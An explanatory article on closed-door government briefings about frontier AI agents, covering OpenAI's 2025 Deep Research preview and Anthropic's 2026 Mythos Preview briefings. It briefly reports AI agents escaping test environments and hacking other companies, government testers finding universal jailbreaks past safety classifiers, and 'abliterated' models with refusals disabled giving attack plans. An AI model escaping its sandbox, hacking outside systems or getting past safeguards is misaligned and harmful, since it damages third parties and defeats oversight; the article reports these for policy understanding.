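# Closed-door government briefings on frontier AI agents

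## What a closed-door briefing is and how else governments learn about AI systems

A closed-door briefing on artificial intelligence (AI) is a session in which a company or government agency tells officials about an AI system without the public or press present. Companies increasingly brief officials on powerful systems they have not yet released, and officials also call private meetings when a system worries them. Most of the companies are American, so most known sessions took place in the United States.

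Governments want these sessions because a company knows its unreleased system far better than any official does. Developers know what data they used in training, which safety problems came up and how the system performed in internal tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues), written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, states that developers keep much of this information to themselves. Developers also have internal systems that are more capable than the ones they sell. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Mythos, a model that staff at the American company Anthropic used widely during the later stages of its development. The company put their average productivity gain at a factor of four.

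Mythos is a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps by using software tools, with little human direction. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions about code, an agent can open the files, change the code, run it and try again, so its errors happen in real systems, sometimes other people's. In August 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that 51 members of Congress had asked the two companies to explain how their agents escaped test environments and hacked other companies.

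Agents' abilities can also jump between releases. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at the start of 2026 agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. By December the leading models often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. An official whose knowledge dates from the last public release may be planning for a much weaker system.

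### Four channels

A briefing is one of four ways in which such knowledge reaches a government.

| Channel | How it works | Who decides what officials see | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing | The company tells | The company | OpenAI's chief executive describes coming models to lawmakers |
| Evaluation | The government tests | The testers, within the access they have | British and American test centres try to break a model's safeguards |
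| Reporting duty | The law requires disclosure | Lawmakers set the subjects, the company writes the report | Quarterly risk summaries in California |
| Information sharing | Findings pass among those who must act | Whoever made the finding | A US clearinghouse for software flaws |

Oversight is the ability of a public body to learn what a company is doing, check it and act on it. A briefing helps mostly with learning, because officials can ask questions but cannot test the answers themselves. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman to Brief US Officials on Next Wave of AI Models* (2026) described plans for such a briefing in July 2026, at which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, would tell the Trump administration and members of Congress about the company's next generation of models. OpenAI had already previewed its agents to officials in Washington in January 2025.

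In an evaluation, government staff use the model and choose the tests, and they can find things the company did not know. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers access to non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters meant to catch dangerous requests and answers. The testers found several ways past them, including "universal jailbreaks", which defeat a safeguard across many kinds of request, and the companies used the results to strengthen the filters. A presentation by either company probably would not have revealed those weaknesses.

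In the United States, this kind of access still depends on companies' consent. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It calls for a voluntary framework under which companies can give the government up to 30 days with a "covered frontier model" before other trusted partners receive it. The government uses a classified test of cyber ability to decide which models are covered. Trusted partners are organisations chosen to use a restricted model early, usually to fix their own security flaws. The order states that the relevant section does not authorise compulsory licensing.

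Under a reporting duty, a company can't choose whether to disclose. California's law SB 53 requires developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for reports on how a model has been used. According to Charnock and colleagues, neither text specifies what a company must reveal about its internal systems. A company could therefore comply and still tell officials little about those systems.

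Information sharing, by contrast, is meant to get software flaws fixed. The June order directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, again voluntary. The clearinghouse is to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm those found and distribute fixes in order of urgency.

Companies have also promised to share information. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes commitments that a group of them signed at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, to be open with the public and to give more detail to trusted actors, including their home governments. Such promises are often vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded 12 companies' safety policies, in part on what they commit to share with governments and the rest of the industry. Seven scored 25% or below on that part. OpenAI scored 10% because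 its policy mentions working with government but does not specify what information it would share.

### Off the record, confidential or classified

Closed-door briefings can have quite different rules. In an off-the-record session, participants agree not to report what people said. The host can invite anyone, and a guest who breaks the agreement may lose the host's trust but faces no legal penalty.

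Commercial confidentiality is stricter. A contract or legal duty protects business information, and only the people it covers may attend. They may repeat only what its terms allow, and a company can sue over a breach. The June order anticipates similar terms for government staff who use unreleased models, including nondisclosure requirements and intellectual property protection.

The law restricts a classified session to people with a security clearance and a need to know, and they may not discuss the contents with anyone who lacks either, even colleagues. In July 2023 the Senate held its first classified briefing on AI. Reuters' *US senators to get classified White House AI briefing Tuesday* gave the location as a secure room in the Capitol and listed speakers including the director of national intelligence and the deputy secretary of defense. Afterwards, in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor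 Remarks Announcing The Third All-Senate Briefing*, Schumer told the public only that the briefing had covered AI's implications for national security.

Stricter secrecy protects information better, but the information then reaches fewer of the people who have to act on it. The June order lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among those that should get better defensive tools, but a classified warning is of little use to a hospital where nobody has a security clearance.

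### Reasons for closing the door

The clearest reason for secrecy is that some flaws are still unpatched. An attacker who reads about a flaw before the owner fixes it can exploit it, and an AI model that finds thousands of flaws makes that period more dangerous. This justification is temporary, because secrecy protects much less once the fix is widely installed.

Companies also have trade secrets to protect. A company that describes how it divides its computing power, or reveals a new training run long before release, gives its competitors useful knowledge. Charnock and colleagues think companies can deal with most such worries by publishing a summary and giving the sensitive details to regulators and trusted outsiders through secure channels. If they are right, trade secrecy is a reason to add a private annex to a public account, but not to tell the public nothing. Bengio and colleagues,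 writing about training data, accept that companies have legitimate grounds for withholding information, but add that silence can also hide bad practice, such as training on unlicensed work.

Officials may also ask simple questions more freely when nobody is filming, and companies may admit faults they would deny in public. Outsiders can rarely judge whether this happens, since they do not hear the conversation.

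Officials may also want to avoid panic. A public warning that a new model can break into banks might lead customers to withdraw their money before anyone has lost any. This fear is reasonable in some cases, but an official who only wants to avoid embarrassment can make the same argument.

Another reason is that major legislation usually takes years, while the best systems improve from month to month, as Bengio and colleagues observe. A preview a few weeks before release can let an agency warn the operators of vulnerable systems or draft guidance, though it cannot close that gap.

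The company usually hopes to shape whatever policy follows, so it has an interest in how officials understand the risk and which remedy they choose. Charnock and colleagues note that a firm that discloses how little its staff supervise its internal models may attract regulators' attention, which gives it a motive to leave such things out. Officials therefore need another source to compare with the company's account, even though that account may be accurate.

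### The Senate's AI Insight Forums of 2023

American senators argued over most of these points in 2023, when Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, organised nine private meetings called the AI Insight Forums. Schumer considered the subject too complex for ordinary hearings, which follow the senators' questions. He wanted experts to talk to one another "while senators and our staffs and others just listen", according to VentureBeat.

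The first forum, on 13 September 2023, had 22 guests and two closed sessions (Michigan Public, 2023). The guests included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Bill Gates, Google's Sundar Pichai, labour and civil rights groups, and one academic, Deborah Raji. Each guest had three minutes to speak on a topic of their choice (Jalonick and O'Brien, 2023), and Schumer and the Republican senator Mike Rounds then led a discussion. Schumer told Axios (2023) and other outlets that more than 60 senators came to the morning session. They could submit written questions but could not question the guests directly.

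Elizabeth Warren, a member of Schumer's leadership team, objected that technology billionaires were lobbying Congress in private. She told the Washington Examiner that the Senate already had a way to question them: "It's called a hearing" (*Schumer AI forum draws ire of Big Tech foes in the Senate*, 2023). Witnesses at a hearing sometimes testify under oath, and senators can press them for answers. Josh Hawley, a Republican, skipped the forum, which he called a "giant cocktail party for big tech". John Thune, another Republican, complained that the format was inefficient because committees were already drafting bills.

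Others saw no harm in it. Bernie Sanders, a critic of large companies, thought an exchange of ideas was fine, and Ted Cruz found Warren's objection odd. NBC News's *Senators voice skepticism about Schumer's AI summit* reports two reasons Rounds gave for closing the doors: to avoid "grandstanding" before the cameras, and to let senators feel "comfortable" asking about a subject they might not know well. The second reason fits badly with the meeting's format, since most senators could not ask anything aloud.

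Warren objected to both the privacy and the limit on questions, but a meeting can have either without the other. The limit on questions probably hurt the senators more, because much of what the guests had said soon came out anyway. Schumer told reporters that everyone in the room had raised a hand when he asked whether government should have a role in regulating AI. Attendees described who had raised which topic, and journalists obtained Zuckerberg's prepared remarks. The case for privacy is also weakest when, as here, lawmakers are discussing future rules with companies that would have to obey them, and there is no unreleased system with flaws to keep secret.

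### The agencies

The main American test centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until 2026, when it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as the industry's primary point of contact in the government, responsible for leading unclassified evaluations under voluntary agreements. Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the government body that tests frontier models.

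The National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the defence department, decides which models count as covered frontier models. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps civilian agencies and infrastructure operators defend their systems. Congress created the Office of the National Cyber Director in 2021 to oversee the executive branch's response to new cyber problems, as Lawfare explains. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy advises the president on technology. The Treasury, the finance ministry, leads work on the clearinghouse.

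Official duties don't fully show who matters in practice. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) cited sources who said CISA had a secondary role in the response to Mythos after deep staff cuts. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that in about April 2026 the commerce secretary invited the national cyber director and the head of the science office to co-manage CAISSI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that by November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. However, NIST lists a CAISSI draft open for public comment until February 2027.

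### Questions to ask of each case

Because roles shift and accounts are partial, the same questions are worth asking of every closed session. Who called it? A company that requests a meeting usually picks the subject, while an official who summons a company has a concern to resolve. Who attended, and did anyone there have the technical knowledge to object? Did the company show slides, a live demonstration, test results or the model itself? What could officials check, then or later, without relying on the company's word? Was the session followed by a delayed release, a repaired flaw, a new rule or no traceable result? What became public, how soon, and did it come from the company, the government or a leak?

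## January 2025: OpenAI previews its agents to Washington

OpenAI called this meeting itself and announced it publicly in *AI in America* (2025), a set of policy proposals published on 13 January. Sam Altman was to hold a gathering in Washington on 30 January to "preview the state of AI advancement" and explain how it could drive economic growth. The company did not announce what it would show.

### The "super-agents" report

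The meeting became bigger news on 19 January, the day before Donald Trump's inauguration. Axios' *Behind the Curtain — Coming soon* reported that within weeks a top AI company, "possibly OpenAI", would announce a breakthrough leading to "Ph.D.-level super-agents". Axios imagined asking such an agent to build payment software from scratch, analyse an investment using thousands of sources, or organise a company retreat down to the dinner booking. It cited unnamed people in the US government and at leading AI companies. Several OpenAI staff had reportedly told friends that recent progress left them "jazzed and spooked".

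The same column reported that Altman would give US officials a closed-door briefing on 30 January. Other outlets soon linked the briefing to the super-agents, though Axios had not written that Altman would show them there. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly plans to unveil "Ph.D.-level super-agents"* said to expect them at the presentation. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO to brief US officials on advanced AI agents* (2025) qualified this with "possibly". It added that Anthropic already offered an agent that could operate a computer, and that earlier OpenAI launches had fallen short of expectations. The Axios column also warned, among other things, that AI investors have reason to present small advances as epic ones.

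According to Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl*, some of OpenAI's fans already believed the company had secretly built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and perform any intellectual task a human can. They had read hints into posts by OpenAI employees. An AI writer known as Gwern Branwen had also speculated that the company was close to models that could improve themselves.

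On 20 January Altman posted that the hype was "out of control again". Altman wrote that OpenAI had not built AGI and would not release it the next month, and told fans to cut their expectations "100x". The post denied the AGI rumour but did not address the one about super-agents. Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, called the Axios article "rather breathless" and asked OpenAI whether it was the company described, but got no reply. Meyer also noted that Altman had added to the excitement less than three weeks earlier with a post about being "near the singularity", the point at which AI overtakes human intelligence.

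OpenAI may not have planned this, but it had announced a preview without describing the product. People had to guess what officials would see, and their guesses made a product demonstration sound like a matter of national importance.

### The session

On Thursday 30 January the guests met in a rented office near Capitol Hill. They included Doug Burgum, Trump's pick for interior secretary; Lynne Parker, a White House technology adviser; Senator Mike Rounds, who had helped lead the AI Insight Forums; and a reporter for Politico's Digital Future Daily newsletter. The New American's *The AI Deep State?*, a hostile article on a partisan site, adds three names from Axios' coverage: the White House AI adviser Sriram Krishnan, the former deputy treasury secretary Wally Adeyemo and the former congressman Patrick McHenry.

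Axios (2025) also listed journalists and policy experts among the audience. Although the session was off the record, it was therefore not closed to the press, as the phrase "closed-door briefing" would suggest it was.

The briefing came just after DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released R1, a model that performed about as well as OpenAI's best public one and had apparently cost far less to train. American technology shares had fallen sharply. Guests asked what this meant for OpenAI's argument that it needed ever more computing power, and Altman answered that staying ahead still required expensive infrastructure. Politico's reporter noted that nobody challenged his answer at the time.

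OpenAI also used the meeting to announce a deal with Los Alamos National Laboratory, one of the government's nuclear weapons laboratories. Axios (2025) reported that day that OpenAI and Microsoft would install o1 or a related model on the lab's Venado supercomputer, where researchers from Lawrence Livermore and Sandia national laboratories could also use it. The model was intended for research in fields such as materials science and energy, and the deal did not give officials a way to examine the product OpenAI was about to launch.

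Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, gave an off-the-record demonstration of Deep Research, an agent that searches the web, reads what it finds, uses the results to choose its next searches and then writes a report with citations. According to a New York Times article that Deccan Herald reprinted, Weil asked for a report on Albert Einstein for an imaginary Senate staff member preparing for a hearing on Einstein's nomination as energy secretary. The tool produced an account of Einstein's background and personality, and five questions a senator could ask to find out whether he was right for the job.

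Weil told the audience that Deep Research could do work that might take a person "anywhere from 30 minutes to 30 days". The tool itself took five to 30 minutes. The New American quotes Altman as having an "intuition" that such tools would amount to a "single-digit percent" of economic value.

Einstein was an easy subject because a great deal has been published about him, much of it reliable, and most people in the room would have known roughly what a good answer looked like. Staff preparing for a real hearing often have to work out which of several conflicting stories about a little-known nominee is true, and the demonstration gave them no evidence that the agent could do that.

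Axios reported that this was the first time OpenAI had previewed new technology for US government officials before its official release. The secrecy around the demonstration lasted only three days, until the launch, after which the Times could describe the task and quote Weil by name.

### What OpenAI released

OpenAI released Deep Research on Sunday 2 February to American subscribers who paid $200 a month. British and most European subscribers at that price got access on 5 February. The product resembled OpenAI's demonstration much more than it resembled the rumour.

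| | The rumour, 19 January | The demonstration, 30 January | The release, 2 February |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent does | Builds software, analyses investments, organises events | Writes a report on Einstein with five questions for a senator | Writes reports with citations, using hundreds of online sources |
| Evidence | Unnamed sources | One task, which OpenAI chose | Test scores and a list of known faults, both from OpenAI |
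| Who could try it | No one outside the company, as far as is known | Apparently only Weil | Subscribers, up to 100 times a month |

Of the three imagined tasks, the investment analysis was fairly close to what Deep Research did. An unnamed insider in the Axios column had praised AI's coming ability "to do deep research", which may have been a hint at the product. Booking a dinner was closer to the work of Operator, a web-browsing agent that OpenAI had released on 23 January, a week before the session. CSET's *Worth Knowing*, a newsletter from a Georgetown University research centre, described Operator's early reviews as lukewarm. Neither product could deliver finished payment software on request.

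Confusion about what Weil had shown continued after the session. The New American said that the new technology was Operator and that it could, for example, connect to government databases.

OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) reported scores that were records at the time. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of more than 3,000 expert questions in over 100 subjects, the new agent got 26.6% right. OpenAI's o1 had scored 9.1%, and the best of the other listed models had scored 13.0%. The comparison probably favors the agent, since OpenAI noted that it could browse the web and run code during the test and listed no such tools for the other models.

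The lead was smaller on GAIA, a set of practical questions that call for browsing and other tools. Deep Research answered 67.4% correctly on the first attempt, against 63.6% for the previous best system. OpenAI raised the score to 72.6% by running each question 64 times and combining the answers. It had also found answers to the test online and blocked several websites to stop the agent from looking them up.

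### What the audience could learn

Axios gave two aims for the event: to show how the United States could get the most economic benefit from AI, and to prepare Washington's leaders for coming abilities so they were "less likely to be caught off-guard". The second is a good reason to hold such a session. A senator who watched Weil saw a tool write a research memo, and so got a much better idea of where the technology stood than one who had only read about super-agents and might have expected a machine that could replace an office. The senator could also question the company's leaders in person. The example suited the audience because Senate staff write such memos for a living.

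But three days' notice was not enough to draft guidance for Senate offices on when to trust the tool, let alone to study how it might affect the jobs of researchers and analysts. An agency would have needed weeks, and probably a copy to test.

Oren Cass, chief economist of the conservative think tank American Compass, attended the preview and soon afterwards described it on Substack as a two-hour "dog-and-pony show" in which Altman's team must have used forms of the word "excited" several hundred times. Cass found the preview "wholly unimpressive" and wrote that other labs seemed to have demonstrated the technology already. Cass also doubted that great engineers necessarily have useful thoughts about labour markets, education or government reform.

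Cass is sceptical of AI in general. In his American Compass essay *Is It Interesting to Say That AI Isn’t That Interesting?*, he calls himself "deeply underwhelmed" by the technology, though he also credits OpenAI's o3 model with extraordinary mathematical reasoning. The launch figures partly support his complaint. A lead of less than four points on GAIA means someone else had already built a system nearly as good at that kind of work. The jump on Humanity's Last Exam was much larger, even allowing for the tools, so "wholly unimpressive" looks too harsh. But neither Cass nor the guests who were impressed could have known either figure from watching a report on Einstein.

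His description of the event as a sales show is harder to dispute. OpenAI was seeking government business and political support for more data centres, and the meeting served both aims. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Politico that the company would find "open ears" in the capital if it could show it was contributing to America's lead in AI. OpenAI therefore had good reason to choose a task that would go well.

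The guests had no obvious way to find a request the tool would handle badly. In the published accounts, Weil operates the tool, and none mentions a guest typing a request. An official with access could have asked about a subject they knew well and checked each citation. They could also have repeated a request to see whether the answer changed. These checks need no technical training, and officials would have learned more from them than from a longer presentation.

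They would probably have found faults, because OpenAI listed several at launch. According to OpenAI, Deep Research sometimes invented facts, had trouble telling authoritative information from rumour, and often failed to convey how uncertain it was. The second fault is serious for a staff member preparing a senator to question a nominee. The Deccan Herald article reports Weil's remark that the tool cites its sources, but attributes the warnings to the company and not to the talk, so it is unclear whether the audience heard them.

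DeepSeek's model faced much harsher scrutiny that week. The company had published it for anyone to download, and Axios described a flurry of reports from security researchers who thought DeepSeek's models might be unusually vulnerable to attack. Outsiders found these weaknesses within days because they could run the system. OpenAI could have allowed similar testing without publishing its own model by lending a few government testers an account.

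Test scores would have been of limited help to officials, as a dispute earlier that month had shown. In December, OpenAI had announced that o3, the model family behind Deep Research, solved about 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a collection of unpublished mathematics questions on which other models scored below 2%. It then emerged that OpenAI had paid for the collection and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Meyer reports that Epoch AI, the research group that built FrontierMath, had withheld some problems from OpenAI so that it could check the results independently. Epoch had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the rest. The score may have been fair, but people outside OpenAI needed results on the withheld problems to verify it.

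Officials had also just lost a legal route to such information. On 20 January Trump cancelled President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and Meyer noted that companies would therefore no longer have to give the government safety-test results before releasing new models. OpenAI had announced the briefing a week earlier, so it was not a response to the repeal. But by the time it took place, OpenAI could choose what to tell its guests about the unreleased agent.

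OpenAI published little about safety at first. On 3 February, the day after the launch, it added a note saying that it had rated the underlying model a "Medium" risk on its own scale and had tested the added dangers of web browsing. It promised to publish a system card, a document that describes a model's safety tests and safeguards, when it opened the tool to cheaper subscriptions, which it did on 25 February. Officials therefore had no system card to read before the launch.

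The delay probably did little harm for a tool that wrote reports. The event led to no known change in the product or in government policy. The administration was still finalising a voluntary review process when Altman returned to brief officials in July 2026, according to Semafor's *OpenAI's Altman returns to DC ahead of crucial deadline*.

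## April 2026: Anthropic briefs officials and Congress on Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. It is a general-purpose model but is unusually good at finding security flaws in software and writing programs that exploit them. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their systems before other models caught up. The company had already told parts of the US government about the model in private, and in the weeks after the announcement it met senior officials and congressional staff behind closed doors.

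### What the model could do

A security flaw is a mistake in a program, such as a missing check that lets an outsider overwrite part of a computer's memory. An exploit is a working attack that uses such a flaw. Writing an exploit is often harder than finding the flaw, because an attacker may have to combine several flaws to get past a system's other defences.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic tested for both skills. Staff put a program and its source code on an isolated system and gave the model a one-paragraph instruction to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, ran the program to test its guesses, and either reported finding nothing or wrote up a flaw with a demonstration attack. Many copies worked in parallel on different files. Another copy then judged whether each reported flaw was real and important.

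In about a month, this process found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest had existed for 27 years and let an attacker remotely crash a machine running OpenBSD, a system known for its security. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings.

The bigger change was in exploits. Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model, turned known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When the company repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model produced 181 working exploits. In another test, on roughly a thousand open-source projects, Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched programs, and Opus 4.6 took control of none. Anthropic engineers without security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had a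 working one by morning.

The model's skill came from general improvements in coding and reasoning rather than specific training, so other companies could expect to develop it too. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, predicted that competitors would have similar systems within a few months.

Outsiders could check little of this in April. Over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so Anthropic withheld the details and published cryptographic hashes of some of its reports instead. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and nobody can reconstruct the text from it. When Anthropic later releases a report, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the company had the same text in April. Until then, readers can't judge how serious the flaw is. Anthropic also hired security contractors to review 198 reports, and they agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases.

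In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) assessed the public evidence and combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit writing, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had thought the two models were equal, partly because they had looked at results from an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

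Epoch was less sure about the model's ability to find flaws. Across 21 organisations, publicly recorded serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also paid for extensive searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a heavily audited code library whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch concluded that the model's advantage in finding flaws probably lay in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better. Anthropic's warning to officials therefore had a sound basis, though the evidence was stronger for exploits than for finding flaws.

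### A restricted release

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) set out the terms of the release. Eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations would use the model to search their own and open-source software for flaws. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and promised a public report within 90 days. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that by 2 June partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and the company was adding about 150 organisations.

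In its launch statement, Anthropic said only that it had been in "ongoing discussions with US government officials". A company spokesperson said that Anthropic had briefed senior officials on the model's full capabilities, for both attack and defence, "prior to any external release", according to heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout*. Miami Herald's *White House works to give U.S. agencies Anthropic Mythos AI* reported that an unnamed company official had told Bloomberg the talks included staff from CISA and CAISI.

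These accounts all come from Anthropic. They identify who was told, but not what the company showed them or what they asked. It is also unclear how much notice the officials had. Many launch partners had been using the model for several weeks by 7 April. Some officials knew in March or earlier if "external release" includes that early use, but they may have had only a few days' notice if it means the public announcement.

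### The call with Vance and Bessent

Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then held their own call with the heads of leading technology companies, questioning them about the security of AI models and how to respond to cyberattacks. CNBC reported that the call took place a week before the Mythos release, according to Varghese's *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release*. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google's Sundar Pichai and Microsoft's Satya Nadella took part, as did the heads of the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks.

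The security firms were a useful addition because they defend customers against the attacks in question and could challenge an AI developer's claims. But they were not fully independent, since both became launch partners in Project Glasswing and may already have been using the model.

A Wall Street Journal article from May, which SarkariForms reposted as *How Anthropic’s Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos*, probably describes the same call. In this account, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, were also on it. Vance warned that such models could disrupt banks, hospitals and water plants in small towns, where local governments could not cope with an attack, and told the executives, "We all need to work together on this."

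The reported dates of the call do not quite match. The Journal puts it in April, but a week before the release would be 31 March. TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* places it later, in the week when Bloomberg reported that unauthorised users had accessed Mythos through a vendor. There may have been two calls, although the Journal described its call as a rare occasion for top officials to speak to so many technology executives at once.

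### The Pentagon dispute and the 17 April meeting

While Anthropic was briefing some parts of the government, it was in court against another. In February the Pentagon had demanded that the company make its Claude models available for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label the government had previously used for foreign companies suspected of helping spies. It also ordered contractors to remove Anthropic's software from their military work. President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, but a federal judge, Rita Lin, blocked that instruction in March.

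By mid-April, Anthropic was barred from Pentagon contracts but could still do business with the rest of the government (Axios, *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*, 2026). Agencies asked the White House budget office what this meant for Mythos. On 14 April, the office's chief information officer, Gregory Barbaccia, emailed cabinet departments that it was preparing safeguards for a possible "modified version" of the model, but he did not promise access or give a date.

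Some officials distrusted the warnings. One told Axios that the government had a responsibility to evaluate every model, but accused Anthropic of "fear tactics" and of using Mythos "to find friendly ears in the government". Anthropic did have something to gain, since officials who were afraid of the model would also want to use it, which gave them a reason to settle the dispute. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser and one of Anthropic's best-known critics, said on a podcast that people should ask whether the company was using scare tactics, but that on cyber the warning was "more on the real side" (Boak and O'Brien, 2026, *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*).

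On Friday 17 April, Amodei met Susie Wiles, then the president's chief of staff, and Bessent at the White House. A Trump adviser told Axios (*Scoop: Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw*) that people on all sides had been complaining, and that Wiles would listen to Amodei and work out which claims were nonsense. Both sides had agreed to keep the Pentagon case separate from how other departments might use Mythos.

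Afterwards the White House called it an "introductory meeting" that had been "productive and constructive". Bloomberg's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) quoted Anthropic's statement on its "ongoing commitment to engaging with the U.S. government". Neither side announced an agreement on access. An official had told Boak and O'Brien beforehand that the government would need a period of technical evaluation before using any new technology, and a conversation between a chief executive and two senior politicians could not replace that evaluation. The meeting could settle whether the rest of the government would deal with Anthropic while the court case went on.

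### CISA was briefed but could not test

Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported on 19 April that the NSA, part of the Pentagon, was already using the model while government lawyers argued in court that Anthropic's tools endangered national security. CAISI, the Commerce Department's test centre, was reportedly testing Mythos too.

Two weeks after the announcement, two sources told Axios that CISA did not have access to Mythos Preview, although Anthropic had briefed the agency (*Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos*). This was odd because the kinds of organisation Vance was worried about often look to CISA for help.

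CISA's staff could learn from a briefing that Mythos Preview found old flaws in well-tested software and often turned flaws into attacks. That was enough for the agency to tell operators to prepare for more attacks and install fixes faster. Staff could not learn from a briefing which flaws the model would find in government software, how many of its reports would be false, or whether a cheaper tool would suffice. Other users' results were a poor guide because they varied so much. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, thought the model was as good as elite human researchers, while curl's maintainers got almost nothing new from it.

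CISA also had to consider equipment that Silicon Valley companies had probably never tested. Chris Grove of the security company Nozomi Networks told Axios that fixing the devices that run a cargo ship or a cell tower isn't as easy as updating software. To advise a water company, the agency would want to know what the model could do against the company's old control systems and how long repairs would take.

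British officials were better placed because their own testers had access to the model. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported continued improvement on short hacking puzzles and significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. It also limited its claim about what the model could exploit to systems with "weak security posture". That is narrower than Anthropic's description of a model that had found flaws everywhere, and more useful to officials deciding which hospitals to help first.

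It is unclear why CISA had to wait. Anthropic chose the first recipients, but Cairncross and other officials were negotiating access for civilian agencies, so the government may have been partly responsible for the delay. CISA had also lost more than a third of its workforce, and its acting director, Nick Andersen, told lawmakers that its resources were "more limited than I would like".

A briefing achieves little without staff to act on it. Jake Braun, a former deputy cyber director at the White House, told Axios in *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) that "engagement for engagement's sake is usually a huge waste of time". He wanted the meetings backed by staff who would follow up on each task, turn the answers into policy, and ask operators how an attack would play out in practice. CISA would normally have done much of that work.

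CISA got full access in about the second week of June, two months after the announcement, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026). Even then, Cairncross's office had not set clear rules for how CISA should use the model. Technology chiefs at other agencies also complained about the lack of clear rules, according to *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026).

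By early July a CISA team was scanning government code with Mythos, and two people familiar with the work said it had already found a large number of flaws. Reuters, whose report Insurance Journal carried as *US Cyber Agency Is Using Anthropic’s Mythos to Audit Government Code* (2026), could not establish how serious they were. Within about a month of getting the model, CISA apparently had a list of flaws to repair in the government's own software, which the April briefing could not have provided.

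### What Congress saw

The House Homeland Security Committee, which oversees CISA, held two kinds of closed session in the same week of April, and they are easily confused. Members' most alarmed remarks were about a demonstration unrelated to Mythos.

| Date | Who presented | Audience | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 April | Researchers from a Homeland Security centre | House members and staff | Models without safeguards, which members could question |
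| 23 April | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately | Committee staff | Classified briefings on new cyber models |
| May | Anthropic | Committee members | Live demonstration of Mythos |

On 22 April, researchers from the National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE), a Department of Homeland Security research centre, presented American and foreign models, with the names concealed, that would answer requests other models refuse. The House Homeland Security Committee's *ICYMI—Politico* (2026) reproduces an account of the session. The researchers explained that some of the models were "abliterated", meaning that somebody had disabled the mechanism that makes a model refuse requests. In NCITE's comparison, an ordinary model declined to plan an attack on the celebrations of America's 250th anniversary, while an abliterated one gave step-by-step instructions.

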